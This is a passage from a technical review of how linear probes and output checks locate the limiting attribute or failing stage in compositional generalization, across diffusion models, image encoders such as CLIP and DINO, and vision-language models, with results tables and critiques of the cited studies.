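Distorted pictures could also mislead a probe, since it must assign each one a value it was trained to recognize. The team examined its probes' confidence on 512 generated images. Among the correct answers, 11.6% were borderline for MaskGIT and 3.6% for DiT. The probability of the chosen value was above 0.9 for 75.5% of MaskGIT's correct answers and 90.7% of DiT's. If the probes wrongly counted some of MaskGIT's ambiguous pictures as correct, its true accuracy is lower than reported, so borderline answers cannot explain why it did worse than DiT.

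This check covers only the correct answers, but researchers rely on the incorrect ones to find a limiting attribute. A confident mistake about a clear red triangle means something different from an uncertain guess about a smudge.

#### Damaged images

The team also damaged 1,600 real test images in various ways and ran the probes on them. These are some of the results:

| Damage | Shape | Colour | Size | All three |
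|---|---|---|---|---|
| mild blur (strength 1) | 98.9% | 100% | 89.5% | 88.4% |
| stronger blur (strength 4) | 73.1% | 100% | 89.3% | 64.7% |
| severe blur (strength 8) | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| moderate noise (strength 0.25) | 91.1% | 100% | 78.2% | 75.5% |
| severe noise (strength 1) | 4.5% | 94.4% | 50.0% | 4.0% |
| half the image covered | 88.4% | 69.7% | 55.6% | 51.2% |

Farid and colleagues wanted to know whether the probes reward bad pictures, and these results are reassuring, since joint accuracy falls as the damage gets worse. (They describe the fall as steady, though joint accuracy rises slightly, from 88.4% to 90.9%, between the two mildest levels of blur.)

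Blur and noise hardly affect the colour probe but cause large errors in the other two, which could mislead a search for the limiting attribute. A generator that drew the right object but blurred it would appear to have trouble with shape rather than sharpness. Colour is the attribute least likely to be affected, so the late arrival of blue in the 2023 study probably wasn't caused by blurry pictures, provided that the probes in that study responded to blur in a similar way.

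The 0% for shape is odd. If half the images show circles and half show triangles, a probe that always gave the same answer would score 50%, as the size probe seems to do. Probably either the test images were not balanced or the shape probe had more than two possible answers.

Researchers can check whether poor image quality causes the probes' errors by damaging real images until they look about as bad as the generated ones. If the probes then make the same pattern of errors on both, image quality may be the cause.

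### One size number for four different shapes

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained DiT models on 64-by-64-pixel images with various pairs of attributes. They measured objects with fixed rules instead of trained probes, for example by counting the pixels an object covers, and confirmed that these rules gave the right answer on every correctly rendered test image.

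One pair of attributes was size and shape. The training combinations used five sizes, with radii from 6 to 14 pixels, and four shapes. Models trained on 75% of the combinations drew the held-out ones in the right shape 93.7% of the time and at the right size 72.3%. The models made no errors on the combinations from training, but size limited how well they generalized to new ones.

In 22% of the pictures, the shape was right and the size was wrong. In another 6%, both were wrong. Joint accuracy was about 72%, close to the upper limit set by size accuracy, because almost every picture with the wrong shape also had the wrong size. If the errors had been independent, joint accuracy would have been about 68%.

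Sethi and colleagues suggest that the trouble may come from the way the data define size. The models receive one number, r, but it means something different for each shape:

| Shape | What r measures | Area | Area when r = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| circle | radius | πr² | 452 pixels |
| square | half of a side | 4r² | 576 pixels |
| triangle | half of a side | √3·r² | 249 pixels |
| diamond | distance from centre to corner | 2r² | 288 pixels |

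The same value of r can therefore describe objects whose areas differ by a factor of 2.3. A model that has learned how r works for circles and squares can't simply apply it to triangles. It has to learn a separate rule for each shape from only a few sizes.

Another of the team's experiments fits this explanation. When they combined size with position and drew only circles, accuracy for size on held-out combinations was 99.7% at the same coverage.

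The errors are less evenly spread than the explanation implies, and most of what looks like a general weakness in size comes from one difficult combination. Two thirds of the pictures with the wrong size were triangles with r = 12, which the models drew about 8% too large. With 20 combinations and 75% coverage, only about five were held out, so each supplied about a fifth of the pictures. By that estimate, the models got the size wrong in nearly all of the triangles with r = 12, but in only about one in nine of the other pictures.

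If "8% too large" refers to length, those triangles covered about 291 pixels, almost the same area as a diamond with r = 12. This could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the models had reused the diamond's area for the triangle.

Models trained on size, shape and position together got size right on 98% to 100% of held-out combinations, with the same definition of r. This result is consistent with the explanation because each pairing of size and shape could appear at 20 positions, so nearly every pairing still appeared in training even with a quarter of all combinations held out.

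One could test this directly by defining size as area and retraining the models with the same combinations held out. If accuracy for size rose to match accuracy for shape, the original definition would be the cause. Sethi and colleagues do not report this test, and they present the explanation only as a possibility.

#### Errors that begin with another attribute

Two other results from the same study show that the attribute with the lowest score is not always the source of the failure. When the models combined shape with the number of objects, accuracy at 75% coverage was only 10.0% for shape and 46.4% for number. In 79% of the pictures, neighbouring objects touched, and the measuring rule counted the merged outline as one object with no recognizable shape. The models had trouble keeping objects apart, but the rule recorded most of these failures as shape errors.

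The other result concerns positions outside the training range, which are a harder test than held-out combinations. In a model trained on size, position, shape and colour, requesting such a position lowered shape accuracy from 100% to 32% and size accuracy from 100% to 79.5%, even though the requested shapes and sizes were familiar. Colour accuracy stayed at 100%. Someone who measured only shape, size and colour would have blamed shape instead of position.

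#### How many combinations a model needs

Sethi and colleagues also varied how many combinations of colour and shape the training data contained, while keeping the total number of images at about 15,000. Accuracy on held-out combinations was about 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, and 100% with six or more colours per shape. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy.

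This seems to conflict with the results on Shapes2D, where DiT saw triangles in only one colour and still drew blue ones. One likely reason is that the conditioning differed. Farid and colleagues gave DiT exact hues, while Sethi and colleagues gave their models a separate label for each colour, and such labels do not indicate how close two colours are. In a test with size alone, replacing the numbers with sentences encoded by CLIP lowered accuracy for sizes between the trained ones from 96.8% to 13.3%, although accuracy on the trained sizes stayed at 100%. But the two studies also used different numbers of colours and shapes, so the conditioning may be only part of the reason.

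### Counting and position in scenes with several objects

Scenes with several objects have attributes that a single shape lacks, such as the number of objects and their relative positions. Jeong and colleagues built a data set called Mosaic to study these attributes. Like Okawa and colleagues, they trained classifiers to label the generated images. They paired ten colours with ten values of a second attribute, giving 100 combinations, and held out up to 80 of them.

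The models were best at combining the colours of two objects, worse at combining colour with number, and worst at combining colour with the angle between two objects. With half of the combinations held out, the team tabulated which wrong values appeared for each requested value. Wrong colours were usually similar to the requested ones, such as red or blue for purple, and wrong counts were usually off by one. Wrong angles showed no clear pattern.

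Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. A model that draws six spheres when asked for seven has learned something about number but applies it imprecisely, while one that places objects at unrelated angles may not have learned how to use the angle in new combinations. These errors can't be told apart when each attribute has only two values, as on the cube, because each attribute then has only one wrong value.

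Jeong and colleagues also changed the data to find out what made counting difficult. Models trained on 10,000 images got better at counting at first and then worse, even though their training loss kept falling. When the team restricted the objects to fixed regions of the image, with a little random variation, accuracy rose substantially at every data set size. The variety of positions had therefore caused much of the apparent weakness in counting. This experiment tested numbers of objects that the models had seen in training, so it does not show that a fixed layout would also help with held-out combinations.

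### Reading position inside a small diffusion model

All of these studies used the finished images to find out what goes wrong. *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?* (Liang, Fiete and Liu, 2024) also looked at the hidden activations of a small diffusion model. The model generates images of a single blurred spot, conditioned on the spot's horizontal and vertical position.

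If a network treats the two positions as separate attributes, which researchers call a factorized representation, it can learn each on its own. With 32 positions in each direction, that would take on the order of 64 examples, while a network that treated every location as a separate case would need about 1,024.

The team reduced the activations from one layer of the U-Net to three dimensions with UMAP, a nonlinear method for visualizing data, and measured how well the result predicted the two positions. The activations went through three phases during training. At first they had no clear structure, and the model drew no spot, several spots or one in the wrong place. Then they formed a disordered surface, and the model usually drew one spot in the wrong place. Finally the surface became ordered, and the model drew the spots in the right place.

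In the middle phase, an output probe would show that the model could draw a spot but not put it in the right place. The activations show that nearby positions did not yet have nearby representations, which may explain the errors. However, Liang and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the spot would move, so the disordered representations might accompany the errors without causing them.

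They also trained models on data that covered horizontal positions ten times as finely as vertical ones. The activations came to predict both at similar rates, although the model should have learned horizontal position faster if it learned the two separately. The generated spots were generally more accurate vertically, the direction with less data. Horizontal position was the limiting attribute despite its finer coverage, so collecting more horizontal positions would have been the wrong remedy.

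The team takes this as a sign that the representation may not be factorized. The evidence is indirect, because two separate representations can also improve together if both depend on the model first learning to draw a spot. UMAP can distort the activations too, so the measurements do not show what a linear probe could read from the original layer. Liang, Liu and Fiete returned to the subject with Mitchell Ostrow in *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose* (2024). *CoInD* (2025), a paper on logical combinations of attributes in diffusion models, cites that work.

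## Reading attributes from the hidden layers of image encoders

An image encoder is a network that turns an image into a vector for a classifier or another network to use. Encoders are easier to probe than generators because the researcher supplies the image and knows its true shape and colour. But a high score from an internal probe can mislead. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) that a linear probe can read an attribute perfectly from an encoder's activations even when the network's own output layer gets that attribute wrong in new combinations of attributes.

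### What training does to the attributes in a layer

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) uses Trifeature, a dataset of 100,000 images. Each image shows one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and tilted by up to 45 degrees. Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 classifiers to identify one attribute and ignore the other two. The training images covered seven values of each attribute, and every validation image had a value missing from training for at least one of the other two attributes. A colour classifier, for example, had to work on unfamiliar shapes or textures, which is a stricter test than new combinations of familiar values.

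They then froze each network and trained linear probes on its upper layers. In AlexNet, they probed the last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers after it. In ResNet-50, they probed the output of the last convolutional layer before and after the network averages it over the image. The attributes were uncorrelated in the probes' training images, so a shape probe could not succeed by reading colour. The team tried 36 settings for each probe and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy, which may have raised the scores slightly.

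Before any training, colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. Shape was less decodable and texture least, though both were clearly above the chance level of 14%. In a second data set, Navon, each image shows a large letter made of small copies of another letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified each with over 60% accuracy, against a chance level of 4.3%. A probe's score on a trained network therefore means little unless it is compared with the score on an untrained one.

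Training a network on one attribute made that attribute easier to read, unless accuracy was already perfect. The other attributes became harder to read than in the untrained network, though they stayed above chance.

Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on data in which two attributes were equally useful for predicting the label. In one training set, every shape had its own colour, so the network could use either. After training, colour was almost perfectly decodable and shape much less so. In two of AlexNet's three layers, shape was even less decodable than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. When shape was paired with texture instead, shape was more decodable. Both rankings also held in ResNet-50 and in the untrained networks.

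The diffusion model trained on small triangles but no small circles had a similar problem, because its data did not fully separate size from shape. The output probes showed only that the model drew the wrong shape. In the classifiers, internal probes showed that one of the two attributes had faded from the hidden layers.

The team then weakened the correlation between the two attributes. The attribute that did not define the label stayed suppressed to about the same degree over most of the range of correlations. It became slightly easier to read than in the untrained network only when it matched the label 90% of the time.

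An attribute can become difficult to decode even when it predicts the label better than another attribute does. In a test with strings of 32 binary digits, the label depended on an easy attribute, which a single linear layer could extract, and a hard one, which was whether two particular digits differed. The hard attribute matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks relied more on the easy attribute even when it matched only 80% of the time. The hard attribute then became difficult to decode, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones.

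Colour was the easiest attribute for these classifiers but the last one the 2023 diffusion model got right. A generator has to produce colours rather than just tell them apart, and the colours in the two studies may also have differed in contrast. A ranking of attributes from one network is therefore a poor guide to another. Hermann and Lampinen suggest probing an untrained network to predict which attributes it will use after training, which takes little compute, but they did not try this on generators.

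### Why an easy attribute can fill most of a layer

A network can get two attributes right equally often and still devote far more of its activity to one of them. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured this by reversing the direction of a probe. They predicted the activations from the attribute and calculated the share of variance that the attribute explains:

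R² = 1 − E‖W f(I) − φ(I)‖² / E‖φ(I)‖²

Here f(I) is the attribute's value for input I, φ(I) is the layer's activations with their average subtracted, W holds the regression weights, and E is an average over test inputs.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first outputs 3 for blue and −3 for red, and the second outputs 1 for a triangle and −1 for a circle. If the attributes are independent, colour contributes a variance of 9 and shape a variance of 1, so colour explains 90% of the total. A linear probe can still read both attributes without error.

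In their main experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to output two attributes of 32 binary digits. The easy attribute was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network reached perfect accuracy on both for new inputs, but the easy attribute explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Its share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard attribute was rising fastest.

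Learning order explains part of this gap. When the team taught the network the hard attribute first, the gap narrowed but the easy attribute still dominated. A hard attribute can also leave many different traces, because a network can compute it through different intermediate steps. The team therefore added up the variance explained by every pattern of the four digits. When they used this measure and taught the hard attribute first, the gap disappeared. *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up, also concludes that learning order explains only part of the gap, and cites similar biases in larger models with more natural training data.

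Rarity also had an effect. An attribute present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than an equally hard one present in 50%, although the network again made no errors on either.

With images, the attribute that explained the most variance depended on the type of network. It was colour in convolutional networks without residual connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past some layers) and shape in ResNets, which have these shortcuts. Yet colour was the easiest attribute to learn and shape the hardest in both types. The order in ResNets reversed when the images showed three objects and the labels had only two values. The variance an attribute explains is therefore an unreliable sign of how hard it was to learn.

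Researchers often simplify a layer by keeping only its principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. With two components, the small network still identified the easy attribute perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until the team kept at least four. A researcher who looked only at a two-dimensional plot could therefore wrongly diagnose the hard attribute as the limiting one, even though the full network makes no mistakes on it.

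The team confirmed that the network was using both attributes by adding or subtracting multiples of the difference between its typical activations with and without an attribute. This could reverse the network's answer for that attribute on every test input without changing its answer for the other. The hard attribute needed a smaller change, as expected from its smaller variance.

An attribute's share of a layer can still affect what later stages learn. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's activations, using a label that both attributes predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy attribute, even though the hard one was fully available.

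### How accuracy depends on the number of training combinations

Uselis and colleagues tested whether a network that has learned two attributes can recognize them in a new pairing, which the experiments above did not. They gave each attribute n values and trained on k combinations per value. With ten colours and ten digits, for example, k = 2 gives 20 training combinations and leaves 80 held out. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, with a linear output layer for each attribute, and selected the point in training at which each network did best on the test combinations. A real user could not do this, so the results are optimistic, which makes the failures more convincing.

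With three values per attribute and two combinations per value, the networks were almost perfect on the training combinations. On the held-out combinations, each data set had an attribute for which accuracy fell relatively little, such as the orientation of abstract shapes (3%) and object colour in Shapes3D (17%). Accuracy fell much more for the other attributes, and it dropped by about 78% on coloured handwritten digits. In MPI3D, a set of photographs of real objects, shape was the limiting attribute.

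Difficulty also depends on which attributes are paired. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that size and height in MPI3D were much harder to combine than wall colour and object scale in Shapes3D.

Uselis and colleagues argue that the variety of combinations matters more than the number of images. In one test they used up to four times as many images of the same combinations, and accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% on new combinations. This test gives their claim limited support because each value appeared in only one combination. If every circle is red and every triangle is blue, a model cannot learn to separate shape from colour, however many images it sees. But extra images also did not help on MPI3D, where each value appeared in two combinations.

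With the number of coloured-digit images fixed at 60,000, accuracy on held-out combinations rose from 66.0% when the training set covered 40% of the combinations to 95.1% when it covered 80%. Sethi and colleagues found the same pattern in diffusion models.

To see what changed inside the networks, the team trained linear probes on images of all combinations, including those that the networks had never seen, and tested them on new images. They describe three phases:

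| Share of combinations in the network's training set | Accuracy of probes trained on all combinations | Network's accuracy on held-out combinations | Additive structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | below 80% | about chance | little |
| 25% to 75% | 100% | 60% to 80% | starting to appear |
| above 75% | 100% | above 90% on most data sets | strong (R² above 0.8) |

In the middle phase, the probes made no errors, while the network's output layers were wrong 20% to 40% of the time on held-out combinations. Both compute weighted sums of the same activations, but the probes' training data included the combinations on which the output layers failed. Someone who saw only the probes' perfect scores would have concluded that the encoder had no trouble with either attribute.

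### When one combination follows from the other three

The last column of the table refers to a simple structure. A representation is additive if the vector for each combination is a sum of one part per attribute. For colour and shape,

f(colour, shape) = u(colour) + v(shape)

The vector for a blue triangle then follows from the other three combinations, because the parts for red and circle cancel:

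f(blue, triangle) = f(blue, circle) + f(red, triangle) − f(red, circle)

The four points form a parallelogram. This makes a successful colour probe possible, but does not guarantee that training will find it. Suppose a researcher trains a colour probe on every combination except the blue triangle, and the probe ends up with the boundary that leaves the most room between red and blue. The table compares three encoders with two units each:

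| | Additive, at right angles | Additive, slanted | Not additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| blue circle | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| red triangle | (0, 2) | (−2, 1) | (0, 2) |
| blue triangle (held out) | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 2) |
| Probe's answer for the blue triangle | blue | red | red |

In all three cases, the boundary with the widest gap lies halfway between the red circle and the blue circle, so the probe predicts "blue" when the first number is above 1. It classifies all three training combinations correctly, but it correctly identifies the blue triangle only in the first encoder.

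In the slanted encoder, changing a circle to a triangle also lowers the first number by 2, which cancels the effect of changing red to blue. The blue triangle is exactly where the addition rule predicts. A probe that added the first number to twice the second would classify all four combinations correctly, but the researcher had no reason to choose it based on the training images.

In the encoder that is not additive, the rule predicts that the blue triangle is at (2, 2), but it is at (0.5, 2). A probe can decode both attributes perfectly on the three training combinations. A shape probe trained on these combinations has its boundary at 1 on the second number and classifies the blue triangle correctly, so colour is the limiting attribute. If the researcher adds blue triangles to the probe's training set, the colour boundary moves to 0.25 and every error disappears. A probe trained this way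 can therefore score 100% even when the encoder's own output layer fails.

Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are enough when the representation is exactly additive and the parts for different values are sufficiently independent. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 combinations would determine the other 80. They treat these 20 vectors as equations for the 20 unknown parts and claim that the solution is unique. One equation is redundant, however, and the parts are not unique, because adding the same vector to every colour part and subtracting it from every shape part leaves the sums unchanged. This does not affect the result, because the predictions for new combinations depend only on the sums.

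### What an encoder needs if every probe is to succeed

An additive encoder can still defeat a probe, as the slanted example shows. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), the same team asked what structure an encoder must have if such failures are to be impossible. They set three requirements for probes trained on a limited set of combinations:

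- Divisibility means that every combination has some region of the vector space in which the probes would give the right answer for all its attributes.
- Transferability means that probes trained on any permitted set of combinations classify all combinations correctly.
- Stability means that probes trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every image.

Transferability already implies divisibility, as the team points out, so the other two requirements do most of the work.

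The theorem applies to k attributes with two values each. The encoder is fixed, and gradient descent trains only the linear probes, using the logistic loss (the two-value form of cross-entropy). The permitted training sets can be either all sets of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, which for three attributes means five of the cube's eight corners, or all sets made up of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single attribute. With three attributes, the large red circle and its three neighbours form one set of the second kind, the same four corners that Okawa and colleagues used. But the theorem requires success from every starting corner.

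If an encoder meets these requirements, its representation must be additive, and the direction the vector moves when one attribute changes must be perpendicular to the direction for every other attribute.

The argument has four main steps:

1. When a straight boundary can separate the two values, gradient descent on this loss approaches the boundary with the widest gap.
2. By stability, this boundary must be the same for every permitted training set. Any combination can be one of the points closest to the boundary in some permitted set, so all combinations must be equally far from it.
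3. Changing the shape therefore leaves the colour probe's score unchanged, and the shape direction must run parallel to the colour boundary.
4. The closest points on opposite sides of the colour boundary differ only in colour, so the colour direction is at right angles to the boundary, and hence to the shape direction. Each change of colour is also the same step whatever the shape, which makes the representation additive.

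The slanted encoder violates the stability requirement. With the red circle as the starting point, the probe's boundary depends only on the first number. With the blue circle as the starting point, and the red circle and the blue triangle as its neighbours, the probe weights the second number twice as heavily as the first and classifies all four combinations correctly. Success therefore depends on which combination the researcher left out.

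The converse also holds in the same setting, so the probes generalize whenever the representation is additive and its directions are at right angles. The team also shows that an encoder needs at least one dimension per attribute, however many values each attribute has. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so it cannot keep all the feature directions at right angles.

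The paper's title makes a broader claim than the theorem supports. Suppose the blue triangle in the non-additive encoder were at (1.5, 3). The probes trained on the other three combinations would get both its attributes right, even though the addition rule predicts (2, 2). So an encoder can generalize from one training set without the structure in the title. The structure is necessary only if the probes must succeed, and give identical probabilities, whichever permitted set they are trained on.

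Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealization and suggest studying approximate versions. They also point out that real encoders train once on a single data set, whereas the theorem keeps the encoder fixed and retrains the probes on many data sets. The theorem therefore does not show that training an encoder on varied data will produce this structure. The evidence for that comes from their experiments.

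### How close CLIP, SigLIP and DINO come

SigLIP and CLIP learn from images and captions, while DINO learns from images alone. In 2025, the team estimated the separate parts for each attribute from two combinations per value, then used those parts to classify new combinations. No encoder was perfect, but the best one exceeded 90% on at least one attribute in every data set. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 did best on attributes such as shape, scale and orientation. The limiting attribute can therefore differ between encoders given the same images.

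They also trained ordinary probes on some combinations of abstract shapes and tested them on the rest. The table shows how accuracy rose with the share of combinations in the probe's training set:

| Encoder | Probe | 25% of combinations | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | linear | 59% | 67% | 75% | 79% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | nonlinear | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
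| DINO (large transformer) | linear | 68% | 78% | 84% | 86% |
| DINO (large transformer) | nonlinear | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| CLIP (large transformer) | linear | 61% | 70% | 75% | 76% |
| CLIP (large transformer) | nonlinear | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |

DINO's linear probe was still wrong 14% of the time when its training left out only 7% of the combinations. The nonlinear probe reduced this to 5%, so some of the information was present in a form that a linear probe could not read. When training included only a quarter of the combinations, the nonlinear probe had little advantage, and on the ImageNet network it did worse than the linear probe.

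In 2026, Uselis and colleagues measured how close to additive many versions of these encoders were. They first rescaled the activations so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the result. Without this step, an encoder could look additive because one easy attribute accounted for most of the variation in its activations, as in the networks that Lampinen and colleagues studied. The additive parts explained about 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% in the random baseline. The directions for different attributes were nearly at right angles to each other, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.09 to 0.12 (0 means exactly at right angles), compared with 0.32 for a random encoder.

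The team then trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. On all three data sets, the more additive encoders had higher accuracy on the new combinations. The same trend appeared when they used CLIP-style text prompts instead of trained probes.

This supports the theory, but the correlation is across encoders that also differ in size and training data. The measure of additivity also used only the part of the activations that the probes read, so a badly fitted probe could have lowered both scores. To test for a cause, researchers could make one encoder more additive without changing anything else and see whether its accuracy on new combinations rises.

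Averaging also hides the limiting attribute here. One of the data sets has six attributes, and the reported accuracy is the mean over their six probes. A mean of 90% could come from six equally good probes, or from five perfect ones and one that scores 40%.

The test combinations were new to the probes but not necessarily to the encoders, whose pretraining data may have included similar pictures. A probe's success on them shows that the encoder's activations are organized in a way that lets the probe transfer to new combinations, but not that the encoder could handle a combination missing from its own training. To test that, researchers need encoders trained from scratch on known combinations.

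### Testing an internal probe on held-out combinations

An internal probe should therefore be scored on combinations that were absent from its training set, with a separate score for each attribute. Testing on new images of familiar combinations is not enough, because all three encoders in the two-by-two example would pass that test. Koishigarina and colleagues held out pairings of colour and object when they probed CLIP, so their high scores are more informative than high scores on familiar pairings would have been.

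A second probe, trained on all combinations and tested on new images, helps to interpret a failure. Suppose a classifier gets the colour of blue triangles wrong. The two colour probes' scores on blue triangles narrow down the cause:

| Probe trained on all combinations | Probe trained without blue triangles | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | a weighted sum cannot extract the colour of blue triangles from this layer |
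| high | low | the colour is there, but a rule learned from other combinations does not find it |
| high | high | the problem arises after this layer, for example in the output layer or in a language model attached to the encoder |

In the middle row, either the encoder or the probe could be at fault, and the addition rule can help to tell which. If the average vector for blue triangles is close to the sum predicted from the other combinations, as in the slanted encoder, the probe has learned a poor boundary. If it is far from that sum, the encoder has put blue triangles somewhere that can't be predicted from the other combinations.

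The remedy also depends on whether colour is present in the layer. If it is present but the rule does not transfer, a researcher can keep the encoder fixed and retrain the output layer with some blue triangles. This cannot damage the encoder, unlike the fine-tuning that made the 2023 diffusion model forget other combinations. If colour is missing, retraining the output layer will not help, and the researcher has to retrain the encoder on more varied combinations.

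The same comparison could settle part of what the 2023 study left open. Researchers could train a colour probe on the diffusion model's activations for every combination except the small blue triangle, then apply it to requests for that triangle during the epochs when the model still drew it in red. If the probe predicted blue, the requested colour would have reached that layer in the same form as for other shapes, and researchers could move on to later layers. If it predicted red, a probe trained on all eight combinations would help show whether the request for blue had been lost or was present in a different form.

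## Locating the failing stage in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers written questions about images by passing each image through several networks in turn. When it gets a colour or a count wrong, researchers can look for which stage failed as well as which attribute. They probe the activations at each stage and compare the probes' accuracy with that of the model's answers.

### How an image reaches the language model

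Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP divides the image into patches and produces a vector for each. A connector, or projector, converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the same format as a language model's word embeddings. The language model receives the visual tokens and the question, and writes an answer. Developers usually take an existing encoder and language model and train a connector to join them. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) describes a second phase, in which developers also train the language model, and sometimes the encoder, to follow instructions about images.

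Each token in the language model can usually draw only on the tokens before it. In most current models the question comes after the image, so the activations of the visual tokens contain information from the image alone, as *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out. The wording of the question therefore cannot influence a probe's predictions from these tokens, even deep inside the language model. If the probe correctly predicts a shape's colour but the model names the wrong colour, the correct colour information did reach the language model.

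### Overlapping circles and crossing lines

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) made early use of this comparison in *Vision language models are blind*. Their BlindTest has seven tasks that people find trivial, such as telling whether two circles overlap or counting how often two lines cross. Four commercial models averaged 58.07% accuracy, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 77.84%. Newer models have since replaced all four, but researchers still use the same kind of test to find where a failure arises.

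The models did much better when the shapes were further apart, so they could probably parse the questions. Either the encoder failed to represent neighbouring shapes separately, or the language model used the encoder's output incorrectly.

Nobody outside the companies could probe the commercial models, so the team probed two small open ones, Phi-3.5 and the smallest LLaVA-OneVision. At two points, before and after the projector, they averaged each image's patch vectors and trained a linear classifier on the averages.

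| Model and encoder | Task | Chance | Probe before projector | Probe after projector | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (CLIP) | line crossings | 33% | 99.47% | 99.58% | 33.14% |
| Phi-3.5 (CLIP) | two circles | 50% | 99.82% | 99.73% | 73.21% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (SigLIP) | line crossings | 33% | 100% | 100% | 37.78% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (SigLIP) | two circles | 50% | 100% | 100% | 83.63% |

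(The paper's caption pairs the models with the opposite encoders, but its text gives this pairing.)

Both models performed close to chance at counting line crossings, although a linear probe on the vectors entering the language model gave the right count almost every time. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues concluded that the language models had the information but failed to turn it into correct answers.

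A comparison between two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision supports this without a probe. The smallest and largest versions use the same encoder, but their language models have 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Average BlindTest accuracy was 18.82% for the smallest version and 45.92% for the largest.

### What a probe and an answer show together

A probe and a model can each succeed or fail, which gives four cases. Success means accuracy clearly above what is possible without the image.

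| Probe at a given stage | Model's answers | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | right | The information reached this stage. The model may still have used a different cue to answer. |
| succeeds | wrong | The information reached this stage. A later stage lost it, or did not use it in the way the question required. |
| fails | right | The probe missed information that the model used, unless the model could answer without the image. |
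| fails | wrong | The information may be missing, or present in a form that neither the probe nor the model could read. A stronger probe, or one at an earlier stage, can help to decide. |

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, found examples of both mixed cases in a single model. They trained linear probes on the encoder, the projector and the output of the language model, and also scored the written answers. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters:

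| Attribute | Chance | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Language model probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breed of dog | 7% | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| number of objects | 25% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| relative position of two objects | 25% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

For dog breeds, nearly all of the loss in accuracy came after the projector. Chandhok and colleagues suspect the training data, because only 0.17% of LLaVA's image training examples concerned dog breeds. In the related LLaVA-NEXT, increasing the language model from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised the accuracy of the written answers from 31.0% to 49.4%, still well below the encoder probe's score of about 91%.

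The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 did better than the probes on position. It answered 74.0% of the questions correctly, while the encoder probe scored 50.5%. A language model without the images scored 25.6%, so LLaVA-1.5's correct answers beyond that level must have depended on information that passed through the encoder. The paper's explanation, that the encoder loses information about position, therefore cannot be complete.

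The probe's design is a more likely cause. Chandhok and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the patches before training the probe, which removes much of the information about where each object was. The language model received each patch's vector separately. Someone who trusted the probe would have replaced the encoder, even though it had preserved more information about position than the probe could detect.

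The failing stage also depends on the attribute. A single probe score for "visual information" would hide this, just as joint accuracy hides which attribute is limiting.

### The objection from the probe's extra training

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained their circle probes on 8,880 labelled images of exactly this task, while the vision-language models received only the question. A gap between the two may therefore reflect the probes' extra training, and the language model might also have succeeded with training on the task.

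One of the team's results makes this more plausible. A probe trained on circles that nearly touched or barely overlapped was also perfect on circles with wider gaps or larger overlaps, but a probe trained only on easy, widely spaced cases did poorly on the close ones. A rule for overlap learned from easy images may therefore fail on hard ones even when the encoder has kept all the necessary detail, and a language model that had mostly seen easy cases could fail for the same reason.

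The team tried giving models two worked examples in the prompt, which did not help. But two examples are hardly comparable to 8,880.

The objection weakens the claim that the language model cannot use the information, but not the claim that the information was in the encoder, since training a classifier on frozen vectors cannot add details of a new test image. To separate the two claims, researchers need either a way to read the encoder without training or a system given the same training as the probe.

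Comparing probes at different stages also helps. Chandhok and colleagues trained the same type of classifier on the same labels at every stage, so extra training cannot explain why the probe's accuracy on dog breeds fell from 88.7% to 25.9% inside the language model. They averaged the language model's output tokens, which could explain part of the drop, because only a few tokens may carry information about the breed.

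### Reading the encoder without training a probe

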